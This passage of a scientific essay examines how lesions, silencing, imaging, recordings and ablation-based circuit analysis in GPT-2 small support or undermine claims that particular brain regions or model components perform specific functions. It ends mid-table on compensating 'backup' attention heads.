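Defenders of the method reply that a double dissociation is ordinary evidence and that the method never depended on a special rule of logic. They say a double dissociation favours separate mechanisms when these explain it better than the alternatives do. Chater partly agrees. He denies that double dissociation, as an abstract principle, can reliably uncover cognitive structure, but thinks that even a single dissociation can count against a particular model. For example, some networks with a single reading route cannot easily reproduce WB's inability to read made-up words. The defenders' view seems right, but it requires researchers to compare explicit models before drawing any conclusions about modules.

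### Temporary silencing

Patients and laboratory animals have usually had days or years to adapt to a lesion before anyone tests them. Researchers can avoid this delay in animals by silencing a region for seconds or hours with a drug or, in genetically modified animals, with light. But Timothy Otchy and colleagues found in 2015 that the immediate effect of silencing a region can be more misleading about what the region does than the effect of a permanent lesion.

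In one study, briefly silencing the motor cortex of rats severely disrupted a precise sequence of movements they had learned. Silencing a region called Nif in adult zebra finches did the same to their learned courtship songs. Yet both skills recovered without retraining after the same regions were permanently destroyed. If a skill can return after a region is destroyed, that region cannot be the only place that stores or produces it.

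In the finches, Otchy and colleagues traced the discrepancy to HVC, a region that receives signals from Nif and helps control song. Suddenly silencing Nif deprived HVC of its normal input, and HVC stopped working properly. In the days after a permanent lesion, both HVC's activity and the song returned towards normal. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites this result to show that an intervention can prove a region causally relevant without revealing what the region does. The result also violates, in living animals, the locality assumption that Farah had criticised using artificial networks.

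Permanent lesions have the opposite weakness. A bird that sings normally a week after losing Nif may be using tissue that contributed little to song before. Researchers need to test soon after the intervention and again later to tell whether a region is normally involved and whether the task can be done without it. Hu and colleagues point out that later components of a language model can also partly compensate for a removed attention head, though they do so within a single run.

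Nuo Li and colleagues used temporary silencing to study how two regions share a job. In their 2016 experiment, mice received a signal telling them whether to lick to the left or the right, but had to wait before responding. During the delay, neurons in an area at the front of the cortex, the anterior lateral motor cortex or ALM, were active in a pattern that predicted the coming movement. Each hemisphere has its own ALM, and the experiment tested three possible arrangements:

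- Each side might keep the plan by itself, with no help from the other.
- Both sides might keep a copy, so that either could restore the other's.
- The plan might exist only while the two sides were working together.

When Li and colleagues silenced one side for part of the delay, its activity was disrupted but quickly returned to the pattern for the correct movement. When they silenced both sides, the pattern did not recover before the delay ended. A side working alone could not have recovered the lost plan, so the intact side must have supplied it. The researchers then cut the main fibre bundle between the hemispheres and found that each hemisphere could still maintain a plan. This rules out the third arrangement and favours the second.

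An experimenter who had silenced ALM on only one side, and looked only at the activity at the end of the delay, might have concluded that ALM did not matter. Silencing both sides together, and never one alone, would have shown that ALM mattered but would not have revealed the redundancy between the sides. The left and right ALMs share a job, as a pair of kidneys does.

### Lesion network mapping

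Patients with the same symptom often have lesions in different places, which is awkward for anyone who wants to assign the symptom to one region. Joutsa, Corp and Fox (2022), in *Lesion network mapping for symptom localization*, review a method that assigns it to a circuit instead. The idea, which Aaron Boes and colleagues introduced in 2015, is that lesions in different places may disturb the same network, just as breaks at different points can cut off the same power line. The method has three steps:

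1. Researchers mark each patient's lesion on a standard map of the brain.
2. They take scans of about 1,000 healthy people at rest and calculate how closely activity at the lesion's location rises and falls with activity everywhere else. This correlation is called functional connectivity.
3. They combine the maps for all the patients and look for regions connected to most of the lesions.

The patients supply only the locations of their lesions. All the information about connections comes from scans of the healthy people, and researchers often use the same set of scans for every condition. More than 200 studies have used or discussed the method. In January 2026, The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool* reported that at least seven clinical trials were relying on the method's maps, some of them to choose targets for brain stimulation.

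In the same month, van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, showed that the three steps reduce to adding up rows of a table. Let C be a matrix whose entry in row i and column r is the average connectivity between regions i and r in healthy people. Let M be a second matrix with one row per patient, which marks the regions that the patient's lesion covers. Then

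lesion network map = sum of the rows of (M × C)

Multiplying by M simply picks out the rows of C that match the lesions. For example, suppose a brain has one hub that is well connected to everything, and three other regions, X, Y and Z, that are poorly connected to one another. Leaving out each region's connection to itself, three of the rows might be:

| Lesion | Hub | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
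| X | 0.6 | – | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.1 | – | 0.1 |
| Z | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | – |

If the patients with one disorder have lesions in X and Y, the hub scores 1.2 and no other region scores above 0.2. The same is true for a disorder with lesions in Y and Z. Because the hub is connected to everything, both maps would point to it, even though no patient had damage there. If lesions are spread evenly over the whole brain, M selects every row once and the map is the sum of all the rows, regardless of the symptom. Even simulated sets of 20 to 25 scattered lesions, a typical number for a study, gave maps whose correlation with this sum was above 0.62.

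Van den Heuvel and colleagues then re-analysed 102 published networks from 72 studies. The average correlation between maps was 0.40, and some regions, including the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, appeared in up to 74% of them. They found a significant trace of the summed rows in 78 of the 102. They also moved the lesions to random places. When they did this 1,000 times for lesions that disrupt people's sense of controlling their own actions, the random maps had a median correlation of 0.75 or 0.84 with the real one, depending on the randomisation method.

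These results make similarity between two maps very poor evidence that two disorders share a circuit. The maps could still contain information specific to a disorder. An average correlation of 0.40 leaves a lot of room for differences, and the algebra does not make every map the same. Lesions confined to visual areas, for example, would select the rows of C for those areas, so M can carry information even if C never changes. Van den Heuvel and colleagues also found that nine general properties of C accounted for 93% of the variation in the maps they tested. This does not rule out disorder-specific information, because any map made by adding rows of C will reflect C's main patterns, and the disorder could still affect which ones it reflects.

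They therefore also compared real maps with maps from random lesions. Of the 78 networks for which they had lesion data, 70 did not differ significantly from maps of random synthetic lesions. In a second test, they shuffled the lesions but kept the same number in each of the brain's main networks, and 71 did not differ significantly from the resulting maps. This is stronger evidence against the published maps than the algebra is, because it directly tests whether the lesions' locations made a difference.

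Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox, two leading users of the method, replied in a preprint, *The methodological foundations of lesion network mapping remain sound*. According to Askham (2026), in *'Overdue' debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, they re-analysed their data with neuroimaging statisticians and concluded that the findings were specific to particular conditions. Their main objection is that the critics left out specificity testing, which compares lesions that cause one symptom with lesions that cause others. This comparison should exclude a hub connected to everything, because the hub would score highly in both groups.

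Van den Heuvel does not think further testing can overcome the dependence on a single table of connections. His paper had already argued that the usual comparison is weak, because a large mixture of other lesions gives roughly the sum of all the table's rows, and a map can easily differ from that sum. Fox conceded that he and his colleagues had never published a clear guide to the analysis, so a reader could easily miss the importance of the specificity tests.

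In *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (May 2026) proposed a version of lesion network mapping with a stricter test. They move each set of lesions to random places 10,000 times, preserving the lesions' sizes, shapes and overlap, and make a map each time. They count a region only if it is connected more consistently to the real lesions than to the random ones. A hub therefore needs more consistent connections to the real lesions than a poorly connected region does.

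This test linked lesions that cause visual problems to the visual cortex and a relay station that feeds it, lesions that cause amnesia to areas including the hippocampus, and lesions associated with stuttering to the putamen, a structure involved in movement. It found nothing significant for migraine, a mixture of lesions from different conditions, or synthetic lesions, as we would hope of a test that controls false alarms. Cui and colleagues also compared patients who were unaware of their own paralysis with patients who were unaware of their own blindness. After they removed what the two maps had in common, what remained was mainly in the motor system for the first group and the visual system for the second.

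This is reasonable evidence that some maps depend on where the lesions are, but it may not reveal much beyond those locations. Lesions that cause visual problems tend to lie in the visual system, whose regions are strongly connected to one another, so the map could largely restate where the damage was. Van den Heuvel's second test was designed to rule this out by preserving the number of lesions in each network, but the new version does not preserve that number.

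Even a map that passed every such test would rest on correlations in healthy brains. Hirabayashi and colleagues (2026), in *From Lesion Network Mapping in Humans to Causal Circuit Validation in Animals*, point out that it could not show which part of a circuit causes the symptom, or whether doctors should stimulate or suppress that part. They suggest treating the maps as lists of candidates and testing these in animals by changing the activity of particular regions and pathways.

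### How strong a claim damage can support

A recent dispute about the role of visual area MT in seeing motion shows that the same lesions can support one strength of localization claim and undermine another. Lugtmeijer, de Haan and Scholte (2025), in *Reply*, defended a study of 307 stroke patients against the charge that they had mistaken a lack of statistical significance for evidence against modules. Nine of the patients had damage to MT, and five of these still perceived motion normally. Of the 25 patients who had trouble perceiving motion, 21 had no damage to MT. Lugtmeijer and colleagues conclude that vision relies on distributed processing.

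The same figures suggest that MT does contribute. Four of the nine patients with MT damage (44%) had trouble with motion. If all 307 patients took the motion test, only 21 of the other 298 (7%) did. Nine patients are too few for a precise estimate, but the sixfold difference is what we would expect if both MT and other areas mattered.

The five patients who kept normal motion perception count against the claim that motion perception always requires an intact MT. They are weaker evidence that motion perception is possible without MT, because a stroke may destroy only part of an area and usually damages only one side of the brain. Li's mice kept their plans when researchers briefly silenced ALM on one side, and would have seemed not to need the area if nobody had silenced both sides. Lugtmeijer and colleagues regard partial lesions and backup pathways as excuses that defenders of modules add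 afterwards. But these explanations are more than excuses because researchers can check them, by measuring how much of an area survives and by comparing patients who have damage on one side with those who have it on both.

Establishing selectivity requires more than one deficit. A double dissociation that passes the stricter test is good evidence that two regions contribute differently to two tasks. It supports a claim about sub-capacities only if researchers have described the tasks correctly. In Plaut's network, for example, they could correctly conclude that two parts contribute differently but mislabel what each contributes.

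Exclusivity is the hardest to support. The best evidence from damage would be a permanent loss of an ability after complete removal of an area on both sides of the brain, as when Lashley's rats could no longer learn to tell shapes apart. But the same loss would follow if the area only supplied something that another area needed and could not replace, as a fuel pipe supplies an engine. To distinguish these cases, researchers also have to find out what the area does in an intact brain.

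## Evidence from brain imaging and recording

Imaging and recording let researchers observe a brain at work without damaging it. The most common method, functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), measures activity indirectly. When neurons in an area become more active, more oxygen-rich blood flows there over the next few seconds, and the scanner detects the change. The scanner gives one value for each voxel, a small block of tissue, often about 2 mm across, that contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. *A tight relationship between BOLD fMRI activation/deactivation and increase/decrease in single neuron responses* (2025) compares this signal with the firing of individual neurons in the human fusiform gyrus, a fold on the underside of the brain, and reports a close match for both rises and falls in activity.

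Electrodes measure electrical activity directly. Thin electrodes inside the brain can detect the firing of single neurons. Surgeons also place electrodes on the brain's surface, usually to find the source of epileptic seizures, and these record the combined activity of nearby neurons. Both kinds are accurate to thousandths of a second, but they record only the activity near them.

When neuroscientists call an area active during a task, they usually mean that it is more active than during a comparison task. This greater activity does not show that the task depends on the area. A speedometer needle moves whenever a car does, but the car would run without it. An area may likewise receive a copy of a signal that other areas use, or do something that accompanies the task without contributing to it.

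### Inferring a mental process from activity

Researchers often infer a mental process from activity in a brain area, a practice called reverse inference. For example, they might infer fear from activity in the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, because pictures of frightened faces reliably activate it. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* (2025) points out that learning, surprise and attention activate the amygdala too. Activity there during another task therefore doesn't by itself show that the participants felt fear.

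The psychologist Russell Poldrack made an influential criticism of such reasoning in 2006. Bayes' rule, which *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* applies to the problem, shows how strong an inference from activity can be:

P(process | activity) = P(activity | process) × P(process) / P(activity)

Suppose a region is active in 80% of tasks that use a process and in 20% of tasks that do not, and that before the scan there was a 30% chance that the task used the process. Out of 100 tasks, 30 use the process, and the region is active in 24 of them. It is also active in 14 of the 70 tasks that do not use the process. The region is therefore active in 38 tasks, 24 of which use the process, so seeing activity raises the probability that the task used the process from 30% to about 63%.

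The result depends heavily on how often the region is active without the process:

| Active in tasks that use the process | Active in tasks that do not | Probability of the process, given activity |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 94% |
| 80% | 20% | 63% |
| 80% | 60% | 36% |
| 80% | 80% | 30% |

Reverse inference is therefore only as reliable as the region is selective. In the last row, the region is active in most tasks that use the process, but its activity provides no information about whether a task uses that process. The anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, came close to this case. *When fixing problems kills personal development* recounts that in many papers, activity there was interpreted as a sign of conflict between competing responses, until researchers found that mental or physical effort activates the region without conflict.

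The same source argues that some researchers overreacted by rejecting every reverse inference. An increase from 30% to 63% is evidence, and researchers can strengthen the inference by choosing a task that makes the process more likely in the first place. If the starting probability were 60%, activity would raise it to 86%. Researchers can also look at several regions together. A second region with the same figures would raise 63% to 87% if the two regions' responses were independent once we knew whether the task used the process. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* describes how researchers pool many studies to learn which patterns of activity distinguish one process from others, because activity in a structure that responds to many tasks is weak evidence for any one of them.

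Imaging can also test psychological theories without knowledge of what each region does. If two tasks use the same processes under one theory and different processes under another, different patterns of activity favour the second theory. The psychologist Richard Henson calls this forward inference. According to *Brain Imaging, Forward Inference, and Theories of Reasoning*, forward inference assumes only that the same process does not use different regions in the two tasks. This is much weaker than the localization assumption, since one region could still serve many processes.

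### The fusiform face area

In 1997, Nancy Kanwisher, Josh McDermott and Marvin Chun described a patch of the fusiform gyrus that responded more strongly to faces than to other objects. This patch, the fusiform face area, became the best-known example of a specialised region in the human cortex.

James Haxby and colleagues challenged this interpretation in 2001. They scanned six people looking at faces, houses, cats, chairs and other things, split each person's data in half, and compared the patterns of activity across many voxels in the two halves. The patterns distinguished one category from another in 96% of comparisons. When they left out the voxels that responded most strongly to either category, the figure was still 94%. Information about faces was therefore present well outside the areas that responded most strongly to them.

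Researchers may be able to read information from a brain area even if the rest of the brain doesn't use that information. Suppose a voxel responds at strength 1 to shoes, 0.4 to faces and 0.3 to chairs. A computer could use the small difference between 0.4 and 0.3 to distinguish faces from chairs, even if no other part of the brain used it.

Schalk, Kapeller and colleagues (2017), in *Facephenes and rainbows*, tested whether the information recorded at a brain site matters for perception by stimulating the brain of a patient who had electrodes along the fusiform gyri for medical reasons. Several neighbouring electrodes responded selectively to faces, and a nearby site responded most to colour. When the experimenters stimulated the face-selective sites, the patient saw an illusory face on whatever object was in view. Stimulating the colour sites produced illusory rainbows. The patient reported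 no other change in the objects, as we would expect if these sites did not help to perceive them. This is strong evidence of selectivity, but it comes from one person's descriptions, and the patient might not have noticed subtler changes.

In *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing*, Schrouff, Raccah and colleagues (2020) recorded from 357 sites in the temporal lobes of eight patients. About half of the sites responded to at least one kind of picture, and 48 responded selectively to human faces. A computer program could distinguish faces from other pictures in all eight patients using every site, but in only two without the face-selective sites. This seems to conflict with Haxby's result, but Schrouff and colleagues had only a few dozen electrodes in each patient, so they could have missed weak patterns spread over a large area. They also measured the first half-second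 after each picture, whereas Haxby's scans covered blocks of 24 seconds, long enough for information about faces to spread.

Schrouff and colleagues also stimulated 52 sites in the fusiform gyrus while patients looked at a face. The table gives the number of sites at which this distorted the face:

| | Back of the fusiform gyrus | Middle of the fusiform gyrus |
|---|---|---|
| Face-selective sites | 6 of 17 | 0 of 7 |
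| Other sites | 3 of 14 | 0 of 14 |

One patient said that one eye of a face "became someone else's". Patients reported no distortion when the experimenters only pretended to stimulate. The three effective sites that were not face-selective were next to face-selective ones, so the current had probably spread to those. But stimulation had no effect at 18 of the 24 face-selective sites. The difference between 6 of 17 and 3 of 14 is also small enough to be due to chance, and Schrouff and colleagues call this part of their work anecdotal. The results suggest that the back of the fusiform gyrus matters more for seeing faces than the middle does, but they don't show that every face-selective site is needed to see faces.

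Stimulation also affects regions beyond the stimulated site. *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation* (2024) describes a patient in whom stimulating any of four face-selective regions made distant ones less selective for faces, including some in the other hemisphere. Distorted perception of a face could therefore result from a disturbance elsewhere in the network, just as silencing one region in a finch's brain can disrupt song by depriving another region of input.

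Other recent work has begun to separate the functions of different face areas. For *Trial-by-trial fMRI-neurofeedback dissociates fusiform and occipital contributions to face detection and recognition*, Peek, Koush and Vuilleumier (2026) trained 22 people to raise activity in either the fusiform face area or a second face area further back, by showing them that area's activity level while they were in the scanner. As the title indicates, the two areas contributed differently to noticing that a face is present and recognising whose it is. But raising activity in one area also raised it in other parts of the face network, so this method does not completely isolate an area either.

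There is therefore good evidence that the fusiform face area contributes to face perception, and fairly good evidence that it does so selectively. Several other areas also respond selectively to faces, so face perception is not exclusive to it.

### The language network

Several areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, mostly on the left, respond when people understand or produce language. Their positions vary from person to person, which causes problems for studies that average many brains. Suppose one person's language area occupies the same position as another person's area for demanding mental tasks. The average of the two brains will show a single region that responds to both language and demanding tasks, although neither person has such a region.

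Neuroscientists avoid this by finding the language areas separately in each person, using a short task called a localizer:

1. The participant reads sentences and lists of made-up words, such as "U BIZBY ACWORRILY MIDARAL".
2. Researchers find the voxels that respond more to the sentences. Both conditions involve looking at strings of letters, so the difference mainly reflects understanding words and combining them.
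3. Within each of several broad zones where language areas usually lie, they select the 10% of voxels with the largest difference.
4. They measure how those voxels respond to other tasks, or to sentences and made-up words in a separate set of scans.

Using separate scans in the last step prevents researchers from selecting voxels because of a chance response and then counting that same response as evidence. *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks* (2026) also reports that the areas identified in each person were highly consistent across six versions of the task. In *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network*, Tuckute, Lee and colleagues (2026) have since shortened the task by showing each word for only a fifth of a second.

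Wolna, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *The Extended Language Network*, used this method with 772 people. Besides the five well-known areas on the left and their counterparts on the right, they found ten language-selective areas elsewhere in the cortex and cerebellum, and more in the hippocampus and amygdala. They called an area selective if it responded more to language than to a difficult task of remembering locations on a grid. The 20 areas outside the hippocampus and amygdala occupied only about 3.5% of the brain's grey matter on average, so language is spread over many places but uses little of the brain. They acknowledge that some of these areas may also respond to music, gestures or other things they did not test.

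*The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* (Ivanova, Mineroff and colleagues, 2021) lists studies in which the core language network did not respond to mental arithmetic, music, computer programming or other people's actions and gestures. It also cites people with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, who can still solve logic problems, compose music and reason about what others are thinking. Evidence from both imaging and brain damage therefore suggests that the network is selective for language.

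Ivanova and colleagues then found a task on which the two kinds of evidence conflict. They showed 21 healthy people drawings of ordinary events, such as a police officer arresting a criminal, and of unlikely ones, such as the criminal arresting the officer. The language network was more active when people judged whether the events were plausible than when they judged which way the same drawings were moving. It was more active still when people judged sentences describing the events.

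*The Language Network Reliably "Tracks" Naturalistic Meaningful Nonverbal Stimuli* (2024) reports that activity in the language network followed meaningful material without words, even when people had no task to perform. This makes it less likely that the network responds to pictures because people silently describe them to themselves. From the imaging evidence alone, one would naturally conclude that the network helps people understand events in general.

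Ivanova and colleagues therefore tested two men, S.A. and P.R., who had lost most of the language network in the left hemisphere. Both men judged the plausibility of the drawings, and in a second task decided whether a sentence matched a drawing:

| | Healthy people | S.A. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a drawing is plausible | 95.7% | 91.0% | 84.6% |
| Matching sentences to the same drawings | 98.3% | 60.8% | 46.4% |

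Guessing would give about 50% on either task. The men could therefore work out who was doing what to whom in a picture, but could barely do so from a sentence. The network is active when healthy people understand pictures of events, but people can understand such pictures without most of it.

The experiment shows that some people can combine a person, an action and another person into a single thought without an intact language network. The network may still contribute in a healthy brain. S.A. had lived with the damage for 22 years and P.R. for over 14, so other areas could have taken over. P.R. also scored well below the healthy participants on the drawings, although damage outside the language network could explain that.

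These studies localize language as a whole, which is a very broad capacity. To support the localization assumption within language, researchers would have to show that separate areas perform its sub-capacities, such as finding words and combining them into sentences. In Ivanova's experiment, all six regions examined responded more when people judged events than when they judged movement. Wolna and colleagues say the contributions of the newly found areas remain unknown.

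### Regions and neurons with more than one function

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Michael Anderson argues that most brain regions are not specialised for one kind of task. In *Neural reuse* (2010), he reviewed 1,469 fMRI experiments in 11 task domains, including vision, memory, language, emotion, mathematics and action. A typical region was active in nine of the 11 domains. Anderson concluded that the brain acquires new capacities largely by combining existing regions in new ways. On this view, reading and arithmetic differ more in how regions work together than in which regions take part.

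The size of Anderson's regions weakens this evidence. He divided the cortex into a few dozen large anatomical areas, each of which can contain several specialised patches. In the zones that Wolna and colleagues searched for language areas, voxels that responded significantly to sentences filled only 9.4% of the volume on average, and most zones also contained voxels that responded strongly to the memory task and not to language. Researchers who treated each zone as one region would have concluded that it served both language and memory. Anderson's counts are good evidence against assigning one function to each large anatomical region, but not against specialisation on a smaller scale.

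Dividing the brain more finely does not help localize functions if single neurons serve several of them. A neuron has mixed selectivity if its activity depends on a combination of variables, such as which picture an animal has seen and what task it must perform with that picture. In 2013 Mattia Rigotti and colleagues found many such neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys performing a memory task, and argued that they are useful because they make difficult distinctions easier to decode from neural activity.

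Suppose a monkey must press a lever if it sees a red light or hears a tone, but not if both occur. One neuron registers the light and another the tone, each with activity of 0 or 1. A third neuron adds these signals, weighted by w₁ and w₂, and triggers a press if the total exceeds a threshold θ. The monkey must not press when neither signal occurs, so θ cannot be below 0. It must press when either signal occurs alone, so w₁ and w₂ must both exceed θ. But then w₁ + w₂ also exceeds θ, and the monkey will wrongly press when both signals occur. Adding a neuron that is active only when both signals occur solves the problem, because the third neuron can give its input a large negative weight.

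Rigotti and colleagues also found that the population's activity had fewer independent dimensions when the monkeys made mistakes. This suggests that mixed selectivity helps the monkeys perform the task, though a lapse of attention might have caused both the mistakes and the change in activity.

Härmson, Grennan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level encoding of reward, effort and choice across the frontal cortex*, found neurons of this kind in five connected regions of the rat brain. A sound signalled how much reward was at the far end of a corridor, and each rat decided whether to climb over the barriers in between to get it. In every region, some neurons responded to combinations of reward size, required effort and the rat's choice. Such neurons were more common in two of the deeper regions than in the frontal cortex.

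Härmson and colleagues also identified 618 groups of neurons that tended to fire within 25 milliseconds of one another. About 83% of these groups lay within a single region, and nearly half carried information about reward, effort or choice. Some groups carried information about one variable although their individual members responded to another. A pattern across many neurons may have a clearer role than any one of them, as with directions in an artificial network. But these results are correlations and do not show that other parts of the brain respond to the groups.

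### A map of activity across the mouse brain

Most recording studies cover a few areas that researchers already suspect are involved. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports a much broader survey by the International Brain Laboratory, whose members ran the same experiment in 12 laboratories. They recorded from 279 brain areas in 139 mice. They counted 621,733 neurons, though some of these may be combined signals from several cells, and 75,708 were clearly single neurons.

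A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse had to turn a wheel to bring it to the centre. A correct turn earned a drop of water, and a wrong one produced a burst of noise and a delay. Some variables in this task are correlated. For example, a mouse that sees the patch on the left usually also chooses left, so a neuron that responds to the choice can seem to respond to the patch. In one analysis, the researchers therefore compared trials that differed in only one of these variables.

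| Variable | How widely it appeared |
|---|---|
| Side of the patch | 0.5% of neurons in the first tenth of a second, mainly in visual areas but also in parts of the midbrain and hindbrain |
| Coming choice | 4% of neurons in the tenth of a second before movement, with the strongest signals in the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum |
| Reward or its absence | Nearly every area |
| Speed of the wheel | 163 of the 201 areas with enough data |

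The visual signals arrived in the order anatomists would expect. They reached a relay in the thalamus after about 34 milliseconds and the primary visual cortex after about 42, but took 100 or more to reach parts of the midbrain and hindbrain. Even these signals were not strictly confined, since a more sensitive analysis that combined neurons from many mice found information about which side the patch was on in 104 areas.

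The reward signal may be widespread because mice lick when they receive water. Activity in many areas rose and fell about ten times a second, in time with the licking, and Meshulam and colleagues could not separate the effects of the reward from those of the drinking movements.

They conclude that their data rule out the idea that only a limited set of brain systems produces a given behaviour. Recordings alone cannot establish this. The choice signals appeared before the wheel moved, so they were not responses to its movement, but some areas could have been receiving copies of a decision made elsewhere. The map does show that choice signals extend far beyond the areas that most researchers had studied. Finding out which areas the mice need for the task would require silencing those areas, and earlier experimenters had silenced some areas with choice signals without much effect on behaviour.

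Wang, Kurgyis and colleagues (2025) show in *Brain-wide analysis reveals movement encoding structured across and within brain areas* that a signal can be present almost everywhere and still differ systematically between areas. They analysed more than 50,000 neurons in mice that heard a tone, waited, and then licked to the left or right. They used computer models to predict each neuron's activity from video of the mouse's face and paws. The models had some predictive power across the brain, but they explained more of the variation in activity in the medulla, which controls movements of the face and mouth (about 18%), than in the midbrain (about 10%).

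Brain areas also differed in timing. Activity should come before a movement it causes and after a movement it registers. Wang and colleagues shifted the video forwards and backwards in time to see which position gave the best predictions. On average, activity in areas that process touch followed movement by about 13 milliseconds, while activity in ALM, the frontal area that holds plans for licking, preceded it by about 9 milliseconds. However, each area contained some neurons that were active before movement and others that were active after it.

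The mice also fidgeted while they waited, often in ways that revealed which side they were about to choose. To separate the choice from the fidgeting, Wang and colleagues used trials on which a mouse moved as if it would lick one way and then licked the other. Neurons that tracked the choice were 4.8 times as common as neurons that tracked the fidgeting in ALM, but only 1.2 times as common in the medulla.

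Widespread movement signals are therefore compatible with a division of labour, although the areas differ in degree. Wang and colleagues add that finding a signal in an area does not show that the area needs it. Brain areas have so many connections that filtering out every irrelevant signal might be inefficient, so an area may instead keep these signals in patterns of activity that do not interfere with its work.

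### Revising the list of mental functions

Some researchers respond to this evidence by revising the list of functions rather than giving up localization. If a region is active during reading, naming pictures and recognising objects by touch, it may do one thing that all three require. Cathy Price and Karl Friston argued this in 2005 about part of the left fusiform gyrus, and suggested that it integrates sensory and motor information.

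Anderson goes further and proposes describing each region by a profile of how strongly it responds in different domains, then using these profiles to look for a new set of underlying functions. He gives up on finding a single familiar word for what each region does, but keeps the idea that regions do different things.

Critics object that revising the list of functions could rescue any localization claim. If a region is active in four tasks that have nothing obvious in common, researchers can invent a function that only those four use. If they do this for every region, each will have one function, but only because they defined the functions that way. Very general labels have a similar weakness. Almost any task involves some integration of sensory and motor information, so it is hard to say which tasks should leave Price and Friston's region inactive.

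A revised claim about what a brain area does, like a claim that its function depends on context, has to yield predictions that could fail. Isabel Gauthier and colleagues proposed that the fusiform face area distinguishes between similar members of any familiar category, and that it responds to faces because nearly everyone is an expert on them. If so, the area should respond more to birds in birdwatchers and to cars in car enthusiasts. Gauthier's group reported both effects in 2000, though others have disputed their size and whether they come from the face area or adjacent tissue.

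The language network responds to pictures of events as well as to sentences, but S.A. and P.R. lost the network and still understood such pictures. Revising its function to understanding events, however people learn about them, would therefore fit the scans well but not these two patients.

Neurons with mixed selectivity can be tested in a similar way. A neuron in one of Härmson's rats that fires more for large rewards and less when the corridor has more barriers seems to combine two variables, but it might represent only one, the overall value of the offer. If so, it should respond equally to a small reward with no barriers and a large reward with many whenever the rat is equally willing to accept either. If its responses to such offers differed, it would not represent overall value.

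## Evidence from removing and tracing components of language models

Brain recordings often do not show whether the brain uses the information that an experimenter can read from them. Researchers can test this more directly in a language model by changing a component and running the same sentence again. In the best-known attempt to match the steps of a task to components in this way, researchers in 2022 studied GPT-2 small. OpenAI released this model in 2019, and it has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each.

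### A circuit for choosing a name

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so researchers call this task indirect object identification. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, measured how well GPT-2 small does it by comparing the two names' logits, which are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Over 100,000 sentences, the correct name's logit was 3.56 higher on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and it was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time.

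Their functional analysis of the task has three steps:

1. Find all the names in the sentence so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output to look for heads that carry out these steps. They used path patching, a version of activation patching that changes what one component sends to another while leaving its other connections alone. They ran the model on the original sentence, but replaced what one head sent to its target with what it would have sent for a sentence with three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell, that connection had carried information needed for the task.

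Patching the connection from a single head to the output caused a large drop for only three heads. On average, these "name movers" gave 59% of their attention to the correct name. To test whether they copy whatever they attend to, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

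The next step was to find out why the name movers attend to Mary and not to John. Patching four heads in earlier layers made the name movers attend more to John, so these heads must normally steer them away from him. Continuing backwards, the researchers assigned the following jobs:

| Type of head | Job in the circuit |
|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | Detect that John has occurred before and signal where |
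| Previous-token and induction heads | Produce the same signal by a different route |
| Inhibition heads | Steer the name movers away from John |
| Name movers | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name movers | Lower the score of the name they attend to |

The signal about John could consist of his name or his position in the sentence. Wang and colleagues tested these possibilities separately by patching the heads that produce the signal. Giving these heads a false position caused at least 88% of the reduction in logit difference that patching the inhibition heads caused. Changing the repeated name without moving it had less than 8% of that effect. The heads therefore mainly pass on a position, which the three-step analysis gives no reason to expect.

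The account also led to a correct prediction about errors. If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. The model ranked John above Mary 23% of the time when the researchers added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, but only 0.4% of the time when the added sentence mentioned John instead. The longer text therefore did not cause the errors.

This is good evidence that particular heads contribute to the task in different ways. But the heads do not match the three steps one to one. Several heads share each step, and the negative name movers work against the right answer, which is not one of the steps. The circuit also leaves out the MLPs, although the model fails if researchers remove every MLP after the first layer.

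Even the list of heads is uncertain. The full 26-head circuit kept 87% of the logit difference when Wang and colleagues replaced the activity of all other heads with averages. A simpler circuit came even closer to the whole model's performance, so a circuit can score well without being complete. In a harder test, they removed the same heads from both the 26-head circuit and the whole model. By searching, they found sets of heads whose removal made the two differ by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

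Very small models give some reason to think that the task needs a division of labour. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes models trained from scratch on a simplified version of the task. A model with one layer and one head assigned each of the two names in the sentence a probability of about a half. It had learned to copy names but could not also select the correct one. Since this model had only a single head, the result does not show that larger models must use separate heads for copying and selecting.

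### Heads that compensate for other heads

To check that they had not missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues removed all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads now directly affected the output, and the researchers called the eight strongest "backup name movers". They suggested that the model had learned to compensate because of dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. Dropout cannot be the whole explanation, because McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer another compensated, even in models trained without dropout.

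Such compensation, or self-repair, makes ablation understate what a part normally does. Suppose that a main head adds 2 to the logit difference. A backup head adds nothing while the main head is working, but adds 1.8 if the main head is missing:

| Heads removed | Logit difference | Loss |
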